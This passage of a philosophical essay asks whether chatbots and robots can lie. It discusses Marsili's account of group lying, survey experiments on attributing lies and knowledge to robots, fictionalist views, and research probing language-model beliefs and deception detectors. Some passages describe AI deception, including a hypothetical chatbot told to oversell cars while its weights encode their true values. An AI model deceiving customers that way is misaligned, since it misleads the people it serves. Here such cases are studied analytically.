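Marsili imagines that investigators have proved beyond doubt that Volkswagen's board commissioned a device to cheat emissions tests. The company's lawyers then find a loophole under which no one can be convicted as long as Volkswagen keeps denying that the board knew. So the company issues denials that it expects nobody to believe. Marsili thinks the company is plainly lying but doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it knows that it can't. Lackey might say that the company is still trying to conceal something. Marsili replies, following Don Fallis, that you can't conceal information from people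 who already have it.

He also argues that the belief clause is too strict. In a case modelled on the run-up to the Iraq war, a security council agrees that Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, though it can't rule them out. It then announces that Iraq has them. The council doesn't outright believe that its statement is false, but it is surely lying.

Marsili rejects the obvious repair, which is to say that a group lies if it doesn't believe what it asserts, because of another case. BP's managers declare that the chemicals they are spraying on an oil spill are safe, but they have no idea whether this is true and haven't tried to find out. He classifies the statement as bullshit, which philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have distinguished from lying because the bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Marsili therefore counts a group as lying only if it is more confident that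 its statement is false than that it is true, a condition the security council meets but BP does not.

Another case requires a further change to the definition. A university faculty pledges never to accept money from a disgraced donor. The faculty is sure the donor will never offer any, so it believes it will never accept any, but it has privately agreed to take the money if an offer comes. It is lying about what it intends, not about what it expects. Marsili's final definition covers lies about intentions as well as lies about beliefs. A group lies if it asserts p, thereby expresses a state of mind Ψ(p), and is closer to Ψ(not-p) than to Ψ(p), where Ψ can be a belief or an intention.

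This reasoning draws on ordinary judgment, though it doesn't rely on counting survey answers. Marsili says he wants to characterise and refine the ordinary concept of lying, and he expects readers to agree with him about Volkswagen and the security council.

### Whether the definition carries over to machines

The part about deception applies easily to chatbots. If a company can lie without intending to deceive anyone, it would be odd to require that intention for a chatbot to lie.

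The requirement that the speaker make an assertion is harder to apply to a chatbot. For Marsili, asserting something means presenting it as true and committing to it. The speaker must then be ready to give reasons if challenged, and becomes liable to criticism and loss of reputation if the statement is false. A chatbot can certainly produce reasons when challenged, but it is less clear that it has a reputation of its own to lose, as opposed to its developer's.

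Marsili's account of spokespersons suggests a way round this. A group can assert something through a person who has the authority to make commitments on its behalf. If a hotel gives its robot that authority and the robot says that Mary is out, the hotel has asserted it and is responsible for it. But then the potential liar is the hotel rather than the robot, and whether it lied depends on what the hotel believes. That may be a sensible way to think about corporate chatbots too.

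The comparison bears on the argument from machine lies mainly through the belief requirement. Some philosophers think group belief is a sum of the members' beliefs and others think it exists only at the level of the group, but Marsili doesn't take a side. A definition of machine lying could also leave open what machine belief is, provided that we have some way to tell whether a machine leans towards treating a claim as true or as false.

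AI researchers have proposed ways to find out what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether language models are honest, treats a model as believing something if it gives consistent answers across a range of related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often, and such consistency is the kind of evidence one would want for saying that a model is closer to believing not-p than p. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers another method promising in practice, which is to look for an internal structure that represents the proposition. With both methods, it is hard to establish that a model lied because its apparent beliefs change so easily with its prompt. The same problem would arise for a security council whose view on Iraq changed whenever its agenda was reworded.

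The lie-detector prompt in *Did you lie?* uses a definition of lying without the intent clause. The judging model has to work out what the assistant appears to believe and whether its answer contradicts that belief. Like Marsili's account, the prompt allows for lies that happen to be true, but unlike his, it makes no provision for partial belief. Its scale from 0 to 10 records the judge's confidence that the assistant lied, not the assistant's confidence that its statement was false. An assistant that asserted a claim it thought was probably false would be lying on Marsili's account but would be a borderline case for the judge.

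So Marsili's argument gives good grounds for dropping the intent clause for machines and for loosening the belief clause, but not for removing the belief clause, which the BP case is a reason to keep. A chatbot that produces a plausible citation without leaning either way on whether the book exists is in the same position as BP's managers, and on Marsili's definition it has not lied. If machines have no beliefs or intentions, as the argument from machine lies assumes, then they are never closer to one mental state than to its opposite, and none of their false statements is a lie.

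### The experiment that would decide it

To find out whether ordinary people think a machine can lie without a belief or an intention, a researcher would have to remove these states from the story and check that participants noticed. The researcher could use eight versions of the hotel story, in which Ken is a human or a robot, believes his statement is false or has no belief about it, and intends to deceive the guest or doesn't. Mary would be in her office in every version.

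The versions without the belief would work better if Ken had no information about where Mary was and gave the guest the answer he gives everyone on Mondays. He could then still want the guest to believe it, whereas if he wrongly thought that Mary was out, he could hardly set out to deceive the guest by saying so. The versions without the intention could describe Ken as having no aim that depends on whether the guest believes him, a description that suits a robot as well as a person.

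Every participant would answer the same four questions: did Ken lie, did he believe that what he said was false, did he intend to deceive the guest, and did he deceive the guest intentionally? The last two have to be separate because of Wiegmann and Rutschmann's findings. The question about belief is included because so many people rejected what Gaszczyk and Krogulska told them about a teacher's knowledge. Researchers should also vary the order of the questions, in case answering one affects the answer to the next.

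The groups would have to be larger than Kneer's. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 75 and 64 per cent requires about 270 people for each version, or about 2,200 in all. At the 54 pence that Gaszczyk and Krogulska paid each participant, paying them would cost less than £1,200.

What the results would mean depends on the version, and on counting only people whose answers about Ken's mind match the story:

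| Robot believes its statement is false | Robot intends to deceive | If most of these people say that it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No evidence against either clause |
| Yes | No | Evidence against the intent clause, as with Pinocchio |
| No | Yes | Evidence against the belief clause |
| No | No | Evidence against both clauses |

The argument from machine lies depends on the bottom row. If lie attributions fell sharply there but stayed high when the robot had the belief and lacked the intention, ordinary judgments would support Marsili's view that a liar needs something like a belief but need not be trying to deceive anyone. If they fell sharply whenever either state was missing, the traditional definition would fit how people judge robots, whatever problems it has with human cases.

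The human versions matter because people might apply different standards to robots and humans. If people said that a robot with no information about Mary had lied, but that a human in the same position had only been careless, that would be evidence of a separate, looser use of "lie" for machines. It would be a poor reason to change the definition for everyone.

Participants might also not accept the story. If most still said that the robot believed its statement was false after reading that it had no information either way, too few would remain in the bottom two rows to test the belief clause.

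## Do people mean it literally when they say that a machine lied?

According to the loose-usage reply, people say "the chatbot lied" in the way that drivers say a car wants petrol, without believing that the car has desires. Perhaps Kneer's participants meant only that the robot had given false information in circumstances where a person who did so would be lying.

How people treat a word after using it can show whether they mean it literally. A driver who says that her car wants petrol will back down if a passenger asks whether it really wants anything, and she will readily say "needs" instead. She also doesn't draw the conclusions that a real desire would support, such as that the car will be pleased when she fills the tank. Someone who means "lied" literally should stand by the word when questioned and find "gave the wrong information" too weak. She should also be ready to draw conclusions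 from it, for instance that the machine had the right information all along.

Kneer's yes/no questions could not show any of this. His question about intention doesn't help, because people who describe a thing loosely in one way tend to describe it loosely in related ways. A driver who says that the car wants petrol may add that it is trying to reach the next garage.

### "Knew" with and without scare quotes

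Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people would back down from saying that a machine "knew" something, though not from saying that it "lied". They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and spent at least 15 seconds on the main task.

In their story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. The season is either dry, so that the pollution is severe and many people fall ill, or so rainy that the fertiliser harms nobody. Each participant read one of the 12 resulting stories.

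Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how far they agreed that he knew he would pollute the groundwater, and that he wanted to. On the next screen, they saw the story again and rated their agreement with four versions of the sentence about knowledge, in which Jarvis knew, "knew" (in scare quotes), had information, or was aware that he would pollute the groundwater.

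Stuart and Kneer wanted to decide between two explanations of why people blame robots. In both, people take the intentional stance towards a robot and then go on to judge it morally. On the moderate version, they do this quickly and without reflection, and would take back their attributions of mental states if someone drew their attention to them. On the strong version, they consciously accept that the robot knows things. If the moderate version were right, people should prefer to put "knew" in scare quotes or to say "had information" when Jarvis is a robot.

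Participants showed no such preference. Whether the story said that Jarvis knew had by far the biggest influence on the ratings. The four wordings made little difference, and that difference did not vary significantly between the human, the company and the robot (p = .390). For all three agents, participants on average rejected the claim that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as merely metaphorical, as the strong version predicts.

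If they are right, and if "lied" works like "knew", then the reply that people are speaking loosely fails. But this would do little to help the argument from machine lies, because people would then be describing a liar that has beliefs.

### What the ratings can show

Participants could agree with all four wordings without contradicting themselves, though, since anyone who knows that a fertiliser pollutes the groundwater also has information that it does. A person who uses "knew" loosely of robots could give both sentences a 6.

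Participants may not have noticed the scare quotes either. Scare quotes around "knew" normally signal that someone didn't really know, so participants who noticed them should have objected to the sentence that a human employee "knew" about the pollution when they had just read that he did know. But the wording made about as little difference for the human as for the robot.

The correlations in Stuart and Kneer's appendix support the same conclusion. Among people who read about the robot, ratings of the plain sentence correlated at .97 with ratings of the scare-quoted one, but at only .91 with ratings of a nearly identical sentence on the previous screen. Both correlations are high partly because they pool people who read that Jarvis knew with people who read that he didn't. Many participants seem to have taken the plain and scare-quoted sentences for the same sentence printed twice.

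Stuart and Kneer's table also reports two degrees of freedom for the test of whether the agent mattered to the choice of wording, but with four wordings and three kinds of agent there should be six. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of separate differences a test can pick up. They may have applied a very cautious correction, in which case the conclusion stands. Or they may have tested only for a steady rise or fall across the four wordings in order, which could easily have missed a preference for "had information", the third on the list.

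Finally, most of the participants who agreed that the robot knew had just read that it did, so their agreement may show little more than that they had followed the story.

People who saw a milder description of the robot alongside the plain "knew" still gave "knew" high ratings. Someone who had been speaking loosely could have lowered that rating. This remains weak evidence against the loose-usage reply, and it concerns knowing, not lying. A better test would make people choose between "it lied" and "it didn't really lie, but that's a natural way to put it". It would also include a sentence that everyone uses loosely, such as "the car refused to start", to check that the choice can detect loose talk.

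### When people fall ill

Stuart and Kneer also found an unexpected pattern of blame. Participants thought the action about equally wrong whoever did it, but when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, whether or not the robot had known about the pollution. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people tend to blame humans more when things turn out badly.

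The outcome affected blame differently for different agents, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The drop in blame for the robot is less certain. It is based on groups of about 45 people, and it was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not quite significant when it didn't (p = .078).

Knowledge ratings followed a similar pattern. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the human's (p = .027), although the same wording was used to tell them that each one knew. When nobody fell ill, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = .910). This pattern could still be noise, since in the full analysis the outcome did not significantly change the differences between agents in knowledge ratings (p = .102).

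Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm is done, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down what the robot knew and how much it is to blame. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with their conclusion about wording. If people attribute less knowledge to the robot once the matter becomes serious, they are willing to qualify what they say it knows, even if they don't use quotation marks to do so. We would also expect people who had been speaking loosely to back down when the matter became serious.

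Nobody comes to harm in Kneer's hotel story, so lie attributions might also fall if a machine's false statement cost somebody's life.

### What a speaker may think about the machine

"Loose" and "literal" are rather coarse labels. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the unobservable things in scientific theories really exist, and their positions also describe what an ordinary speaker might think about a machine's mind. Suppose a hotel chatbot tells a guest that the pool is closed when it is open, and she complains, "It lied to me."

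| Her view | What she thinks of the chatbot | What "it lied" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | It really has beliefs and intentions | It believed that the pool was open and meant to mislead her |
| Eliminativism | It has no mental states | She is exaggerating, or warning other guests |
| Reductionism | It has no mental states, but it has physical or computational states that make such talk apt | Its records listed the pool as open, and its answer contradicted them |
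| Fictionalism | It has mental states only within a story or game | It lied, in the make-believe where it is a member of staff |
| Agnosticism | She has no opinion | It misled her, and she leaves its mind out of it |

Instrumentalism doesn't belong in the table because it is a decision about what to assume rather than a belief about the chatbot. A mathematician can assume a premise to see what follows without believing it. The guest can likewise hold any of the five views and still treat the chatbot as a liar because doing so helps her predict its next answer.

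Reductionism matters most for the definition of lying. A reductionist guest doesn't attribute a belief to the chatbot, so in a sense she speaks loosely, but she still means something definite. If she learned that the hotel had entered the wrong opening hours, she would withdraw the accusation and say the chatbot had made a mistake. Her use of "lied" therefore still requires something in place of belief. If most survey participants think as she does, their answers give no reason to drop the belief clause altogether.

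Someone who thinks that a chatbot has no mental states can still mean it literally when they say that it lied, if they also think that lying doesn't require mental states. The argument from machine lies depends on there being speakers like this. Denying that they could mean it literally assumes that lying requires beliefs and intentions, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers therefore have to find out separately whether people mean "lied" literally and whether they mean "knew" and "intended" literally. The loose-usage reply succeeds if people use all three words loosely.

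Some researchers who study how people interact with robots would say that surveys needn't settle any of this, because people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking a position on whether those states are real. They point out that people do the same with cartoon characters and with the moving geometric shapes in a film that Heider and Simmel made in the 1940s.

There is a good philosophical objection to this. Attributing a belief to a robot is most naturally understood as believing that the robot has it. It can't just be a matter of uttering a sentence or ticking a box, because people can do either without meaning it, and can think that a robot believes something without saying so. Anyone who attributes a belief to a robot has therefore already taken a position on whether the robot has it. It is hard to see how anyone could believe something non-literally, even though they can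 say it non-literally.

One could answer that "attribute" only means "describe as having", so people can attribute an intention without believing that it exists. But then the surveys would establish less than they seem to. We would know that 85 per cent described Ken as intending to deceive, but not how many of them believed that he did.

### Lying in character

Fictionalism has attracted the most detailed defence of these views, though it sounds the least likely. Drayson's *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* (2021) gives the example of a woman playing with her niece who says, "Your giraffe is on my spaceship." There is no giraffe or spaceship, but the woman is successfully playing a game, not trying and failing to state a fact.

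Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people engage in a similar pretence with robots. They set out to explain why people chat with robots as if they were human while knowing that they are machines. They propose that people treat a robot as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People see a physical object, take it to depict somebody, and imagine the character it depicts.

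People switch between these perspectives easily. Clark and Fischer describe three Danes who meet a robot that serves drinks. When the robot produces the word "Cheers!", one of them raises her glass and answers "Cheers". A moment later she talks to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would be rude if it were a person.

Clark and Fischer also discuss an experiment in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. On Clark and Fischer's account, these answers don't conflict, because the participants were attributing feelings to the character, not to the machine that could be sold.

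"Ken lied" could likewise be a statement about a character. On that reading, the machine at the reception desk produces sounds, and the character Ken tells a lie. A participant could say that Ken lied while being certain that the machine has no mind, just as a theatregoer can say that Hamlet killed Polonius without believing that anyone died.

This account also helps explain how people blame robots. Clark and Fischer think that people recognise the designers, makers and owners of a robot as the "authorities" behind it. If a robot dented someone's car, the driver would seek damages from these authorities. So people may blame the character when little is at stake, but shift the blame to the authorities once somebody is hurt, which fits the inverse outcome effect.

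Not everyone plays along. About half of the people who typed to a robot receptionist in a university building began with a greeting, and the rest went straight to their questions, as if they were using an information kiosk. In other studies that Clark and Fischer cite, the share of people who returned a robot's greeting ranged from 40 to 97 per cent. A survey participant who doesn't want to play along has no obvious way to show it, because "no, Ken didn't lie" is a strange answer to a story in which Ken says the opposite of what he thinks.

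Several commentators on the article were not convinced. One objected that people in real encounters treat robots as actual social agents, and that the idea of depiction is more useful in journal articles than in explaining what people do. Another noted that when a robot greets a hotel guest, the usual assumption is that people think the robot itself is doing the greeting.

The hotel example does seem hard for the pretence view to explain. Clark and Fischer accept that depicted characters can do real things. When a robot kicks a football to someone, the ball and the kick are real. By the same reasoning, a guest who asks a robot for the manager wants real information, and if she believes a false answer, she is really misinformed. Iago's lies don't leave anyone in the audience with false beliefs about their own affairs. If the guest complains that the robot lied, she is at least reporting that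 it told her something false, not playing a game like the one with the giraffe.

Participants in a vignette study differ from the guest because they really are reading fiction. The robot in Kneer's story thinks things, and someone who answers that it lied may simply be reporting what happens in the story. Stories about human liars are fiction too, but they describe minds of a kind that readers know to exist. The robot in the hotel story may have a mind that participants would deny to any real robot. If so, they meant "lied" literally but applied it to an imaginary robot with beliefs, and their answers don't support the argument from machine lies.

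In 2026, the philosopher Tom Roberts extended the fictional approach to chatbots, building on *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024). According to Neuroscience News's *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he doubts that fluent language shows that a system has psychological states, and suggests that people who talk to a chatbot often imagine that it has thoughts and experiences. This would explain why they grow fond of chatbots but have few qualms about wiping their memories or switching them off. He says in the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* that users know that "little is at stake, morally speaking".

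That may be true of feelings, but it is less clearly true of beliefs. A person can switch off a chess computer without guilt and still think that it really represents the position on the board. A lack of guilt suggests that people don't think a chatbot can suffer, but it doesn't show that they are only pretending when they say it knew the right answer. Roberts also warns that chatbots talk about real news and politics and may persuade users of falsehoods. So even if this is make-believe, it can leave people with false beliefs about the actual world.

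Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain how people could get real information from make-believe. On this account, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a pretence, and people can use the pretence to learn about the world, somewhat as they use a scientific instrument. The loose-usage reply would then apply to much more than the word "lied". "It told me that the pool was closed" would also be make-believe, and the chatbot would not literally have said anything false. The guest's complaint could still convey something true, namely that the chatbot is an unreliable guide to the pool's opening hours.

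None of this establishes that people who call a chatbot a liar are pretending. Clark and Fischer have evidence that people shift between perspectives on a robot, but someone who does so may still believe what she says from each perspective.

### Denying that the machine has a mind

The best evidence that people don't fully mean what they say about robots is that their reactions differ from their considered opinions. Banks, in *Theory of Mind in Social Robots*, used five established tests of whether people reason about someone else's mental states, including a white lie test and a false-belief test. The results were much the same for three robots and a human, as long as the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. But Stuart and Kneer report that when Banks asked directly whether the robot had a mind, roughly 60 per cent said no.

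Banks also found no association between how far people reasoned about a robot's mental states in the tests and whether they said that it had a mind. If the same is true of lie attributions, knowing that a participant said a robot lied won't tell us what she would say if asked about its mind.

Suppose 60 per cent of those who read about the false statement by Kneer's robot would have denied that it had a mind. Since 92 per cent said it lied, at least 52 per cent would have said it lied while denying that it had a mind. And since 85 per cent said it intended to deceive, at least 45 per cent would have ascribed an intention to it while denying that it had a mind. These figures are only illustrative, because Banks used different robots and Kneer told participants what his robot was thinking.

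A defender of the loose-usage reply will say that such people are speaking loosely about both the lie and the intention. But "mind" may suggest consciousness or feelings, so someone could deny that a receptionist robot has a mind and still think that it literally had the information that Mary was upstairs and was literally trying to get rid of the guest. That person would then mean "lied" literally too, and would be applying something close to the traditional definition.

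## If people project minds onto machines, what are their judgments worth?

The museum visitor who mistook a waxwork for a guard stops calling it a guard when a friend tells her what it is, and she goes to look for a real one. We can learn from this that she understands guards to be living people, even though she applied the word to something that isn't one.

People can show what a concept requires even when they are wrong about whether a particular thing meets the requirement. A museum visitor who mistakes a wax figure for a guard still shows what she means by "guard". Her judgment is some evidence of what the word means, but not of whether the figure is a guard.

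Judgments that a machine lied may work in the same way. If people call a robot a liar because they project a belief and an intention onto it, their judgments are not evidence that the robot lied, but they do support the view that the ordinary concept of lying includes both belief and intention. The projection reply therefore defeats the argument from machine lies, but ordinary judgments remain relevant to the definition.

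It matters whether people say a machine lied because they think it intended to deceive. The visitor also thought that the figure was wearing a uniform, but that doesn't show that guards must wear one. Her reaction when she learned that the figure was wax showed which of her beliefs mattered. Kneer never corrected his participants in this way, so their answers fit the intent clause but are weaker evidence for it than a retraction of "lied" would be.

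They may even have reasoned in the opposite direction, deciding first that the robot lied and then, when asked the next question, that it must have meant to deceive. That would still count somewhat in favour of the clause, because people would infer an intention from a lie only if they thought that lies generally involve one.

### A robot that paints

Research on art suggests what evidence against the intent clause would look like. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, analysed the answers of 511 people in the United States who had read about either a person or an autonomous robot in an art studio. The person or robot either decides to create a piece of art and splashes paint onto a canvas, or accidentally spills paint onto it while tidying up. The result looks like an abstract painting in the first experiment and a fairly realistic local landscape in the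 second.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it. They also rated whether the painter wanted to make a painting, believed they were making one, and made it intentionally.

When a person decided to paint, the average ratings for all three mental states were clearly above the midpoint of the scale. When the robot decided to paint, none was clearly above the midpoint after a correction for the number of tests. None was far from it either, so participants didn't flatly deny that the robot had these states. They readily agreed that the robot's landscape was art, but they hesitated to say that the robot wanted to make a painting, even though the story had told them that it "decides to create a piece of art".

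The accidents are better evidence, because in those stories the painter does not intend to make the painting. Participants firmly denied that the painter had made it intentionally, but on average they did not deny that it was art, and with the landscapes they leaned slightly towards agreeing that it was. Mikalonytė and Kneer conclude that, on the ordinary view, a work of art does not require an intention. Kneer's hotel story did not provide similar evidence about lies, because most participants said that the robot intended to deceive.

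People attributed an intention to the robot receptionist much more readily than to the robot painter. Mikalonytė and Kneer suggest that people attribute mental states to robots more readily when the situation is moral. If so, the attributions depend on the stakes in the story as well as on the machine, which is a reason to suspect projection. The comparison is rough, though, because only the receptionist story said what the robot thought, and Kneer asked for a yes or no instead of a rating.

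### Five minutes of video

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed only how they presented language models. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 non-specialist adults in the United States to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and differed only in a section that explained how a model generates text (the machine video), what tasks it is good for (the tool video), or how it could be a social companion with intentions of its own (the companion video). These correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

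Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in that video, and it reappeared nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list.

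Language models were the same whichever video people watched, so the difference must come from the presentation. We would expect this if people project minds onto machines, but also if they respond sensibly to what they are told. A narrator who says that language models have intentions gives someone with no special knowledge of AI a reason, though not a very good one, to think that they do.

The effect was also small. Chen and colleagues group having intentions and holding beliefs with other capacities they label "emotional". The companion video raised the average for that group from 1.62 to 2.15, which is still near the bottom of the scale.

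For the definition of lying, those low ratings matter more than the difference between the videos. In the second experiment, five capacities that included having intentions and holding beliefs averaged 2.19, while a group that included knowing things, remembering things and doing computations averaged 5.22. These are group averages, and computation probably raises the second one. Still, many people seem to accept that a language model knows things while doubting that it holds beliefs. Philosophers usually assume that whoever knows something also believes it, but people may take "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions. If so, a survey that asks only whether a chatbot "believed" its statement to be false could miss people who think it knew the truth, so it would be safer to ask about both belief and knowledge.

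The low ratings for intentions are harder to explain away. Given those ratings, it would be useful to ask people whether language models lie, which Chen and colleagues had no reason to do. If people who rate a model's capacity for intentions at 1 or 2 also said that it lies, they would not be projecting an intention onto it, and their answers would count against the intent clause.

There is also weak evidence that using a model corrects people's tendency to project minds onto machines. Some participants in the second experiment answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model, half of whose answers contradicted themselves. Among participants who had seen the companion video, those who did this before rating language models gave them lower ratings for cognitive capacities such as knowing and reasoning (5.41, against 5.83). The difference was barely significant, and there was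 no clear effect across all the videos combined.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin argues that people increasingly attribute mental states to AI partly because developers chose to build systems with humanlike conversation and personas. Jessica, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on a statistics blog, warns that people are bad at noticing when they slip from reasoning "as if" a program had a mind to projecting one onto it.

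### Perhaps the guard is real

The projection reply works only if machines lack the mental states that people attribute to them, and several philosophers now think language models may have some of those states. If they do, people who attribute those states to them are not making a mistake.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments for denying that language models have minds. The first is that the models fail at slight variations of tasks they seem to have mastered. They reply that people have strange lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built it, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The second argument is that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. But one can also describe a human being entirely in terms of neurons, and most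 people don't think this rules out beliefs.

They defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, we can attribute beliefs and desires to language models as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way, for instance as internal states that represent something and play the usual part in producing behaviour. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

Their view also gives ordinary judgments some authority. When people widely say that models believe things, Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence about what "believe" means, though further evidence can override it. A person fooled by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, just made a mistake. But anyone who claims that nearly everyone is mistaken has to explain why, so a defender of the projection reply can't just assert that machines have no beliefs. The argument is reasonable, although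 the ratings in the video experiments suggest that people are less willing to attribute beliefs to language models than it assumes. It would be stronger if it relied on what people say models know.

Shevlin gives a different reason for thinking that a machine could have beliefs. Some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they apply only to systems that work in a particular way. For example, people with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, can still solve puzzles that involve rotating an object in the mind. We say they do this without imagery, rather than with another kind of imagery. Belief is a shallower concept. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farming, we say she believes eating meat is wrong without needing to examine her brain. A machine that works quite differently from a human inside could therefore have something like a belief, perhaps to a lesser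 degree than a human does.

Whether any machine behaves as though it had one is something researchers can test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. One area was medical: should this patient have a test for chronic kidney disease? Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision, and others offered a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For yes/no decisions, their formula is

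log-odds of "yes" to question j = aⱼ + bⱼ × log-odds of z

The values aⱼ and bⱼ depend only on the question, and they determine how high the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer and how sharply the answers change around that point. Only z depends on the case, and it has to be the same for every question about that case. If a model merely reacted to the wording of each question, its answers would not fit this pattern.

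For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from some of the answers and then rank the others correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models fitted much worse. This doesn't settle what belief is, and the questions all concerned matters with two possible answers. But for a philosopher like Dennett, who ties belief to successful prediction, being predictable in this way is a good part of having beliefs.

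If the best models have beliefs in this modest sense, people who attribute beliefs to them aren't projecting. The argument from machine lies then rests on a false premise, that machines have no beliefs, and a chatbot that contradicts its own belief isn't a counterexample to the belief clause. People may be right to call that chatbot a liar in the traditional sense if it also intends to deceive, which experiments on belief don't settle.

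### Or perhaps it is an actor

On another view, a language model is like an actor playing a character. Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* compares several theories of this kind. It takes an example from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who imagine a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth, although the model's weights encode the true values. If the chatbot follows the instructions, a customer might well say that it lied. On Shanahan's original account, as Berger and Dung read it, the model is "role play all the way down", so only the character, not the model, has a belief about the price and an intention to deceive.

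This claim is about what the model is doing, so the customer can be entirely serious and still be wrong about who lied. Her judgment would still support both clauses, since the character she has in mind meets them, but it would not show that the model lied.

Shevlin objects that a human actor has real intentions, which explain why the character behaves as it does. If there is no one behind the chatbot's character, it is unclear why we can predict its behaviour so well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Berger and Dung add a point from David Chalmers: if a model never drops a character, it no longer makes sense to say it is only playing one. An actor who goes to a museum every morning for years and does nothing there but guard it has become a guard. It is an open question how constant a model has to be before this applies, and it is hard to test because a good performance looks much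 like actually having the character's traits.

One experiment did find a difference in models' internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, such as that light travels through a luminiferous ether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether the model represented such claims as true. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

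Training a large model on examples of a character's answers raised the probe's scores for these claims by only 0.05. The model talked like Darwin but still seemed to represent the ether as false, and it defended such claims only 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough kind of character training moved the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 per cent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

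If the probe is roughly right, role-play is a poor reason for saying that models have no beliefs, since the probe could distinguish what the model said in character from what it represented as true. But the result is a problem for defining lying by the belief clause alone. A model playing Darwin asserts something it represents as false, yet it is no more a liar than an actor is. The definition needs another condition to exclude such cases, either the intent clause or, as on Marsili's account, a requirement that the speaker really commit to the statement.

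Keith Frankish, whose view Jessica describes, is sceptical about the intention to deceive in particular. He thinks a chatbot's only desire is to play the game of human-like conversation that its developers trained it to play, and that it doesn't want to inform or mislead anyone. If he is right, people who say a chatbot meant to fool them are projecting, even if they are right about what it knew.

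### Beliefs that don't stay put

A different objection is that a model's opinions change too easily to count as beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and that Grok 4's views on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it processed texts from the opposing side.

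Models' beliefs seem to be more stable when they concern plain facts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how well a belief holds up alongside the other statements that a model doesn't reject. A model may be confident that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, the first belief is fragile. A belief's stability is the share of those other statements that, if taken as true, would leave the belief's probability above the model's threshold for believing something. Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

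Unstable beliefs don't rule out lying. A liar only has to believe that the statement is false when making it, as the instructions to the judging model in *Did you lie?* make explicit. Shevlin points out that people also have beliefs that come and go, such as where they left their glasses. Someone who knows where your glasses are and tells you they are in another room has lied, even if they later forget all about it.

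Instability does make an accusation harder to support. If a chatbot gives a customer a false answer about the refund policy and the right one an hour later, she may conclude that it knew the right answer all along. But the questions she asked in between may have changed what it represented as true. She would again be using "lied" in a way that fits the belief clause, but the chatbot might not yet have had the belief she attributes to it when it gave the first answer.

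### How much weight the answers carry

The debate about machine minds therefore affects what lie attributions show about machines more than what they show about the definition:

| What the machine has | Are people right to say that it lied? | What would count against the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a belief nor an intention to deceive | Not if either clause is necessary | People still say that it lied after accepting that it has neither |
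| A belief that its statement is false, but no intention to deceive | Only if the intent clause is unnecessary | People still say that it lied after accepting that it has no such intention |
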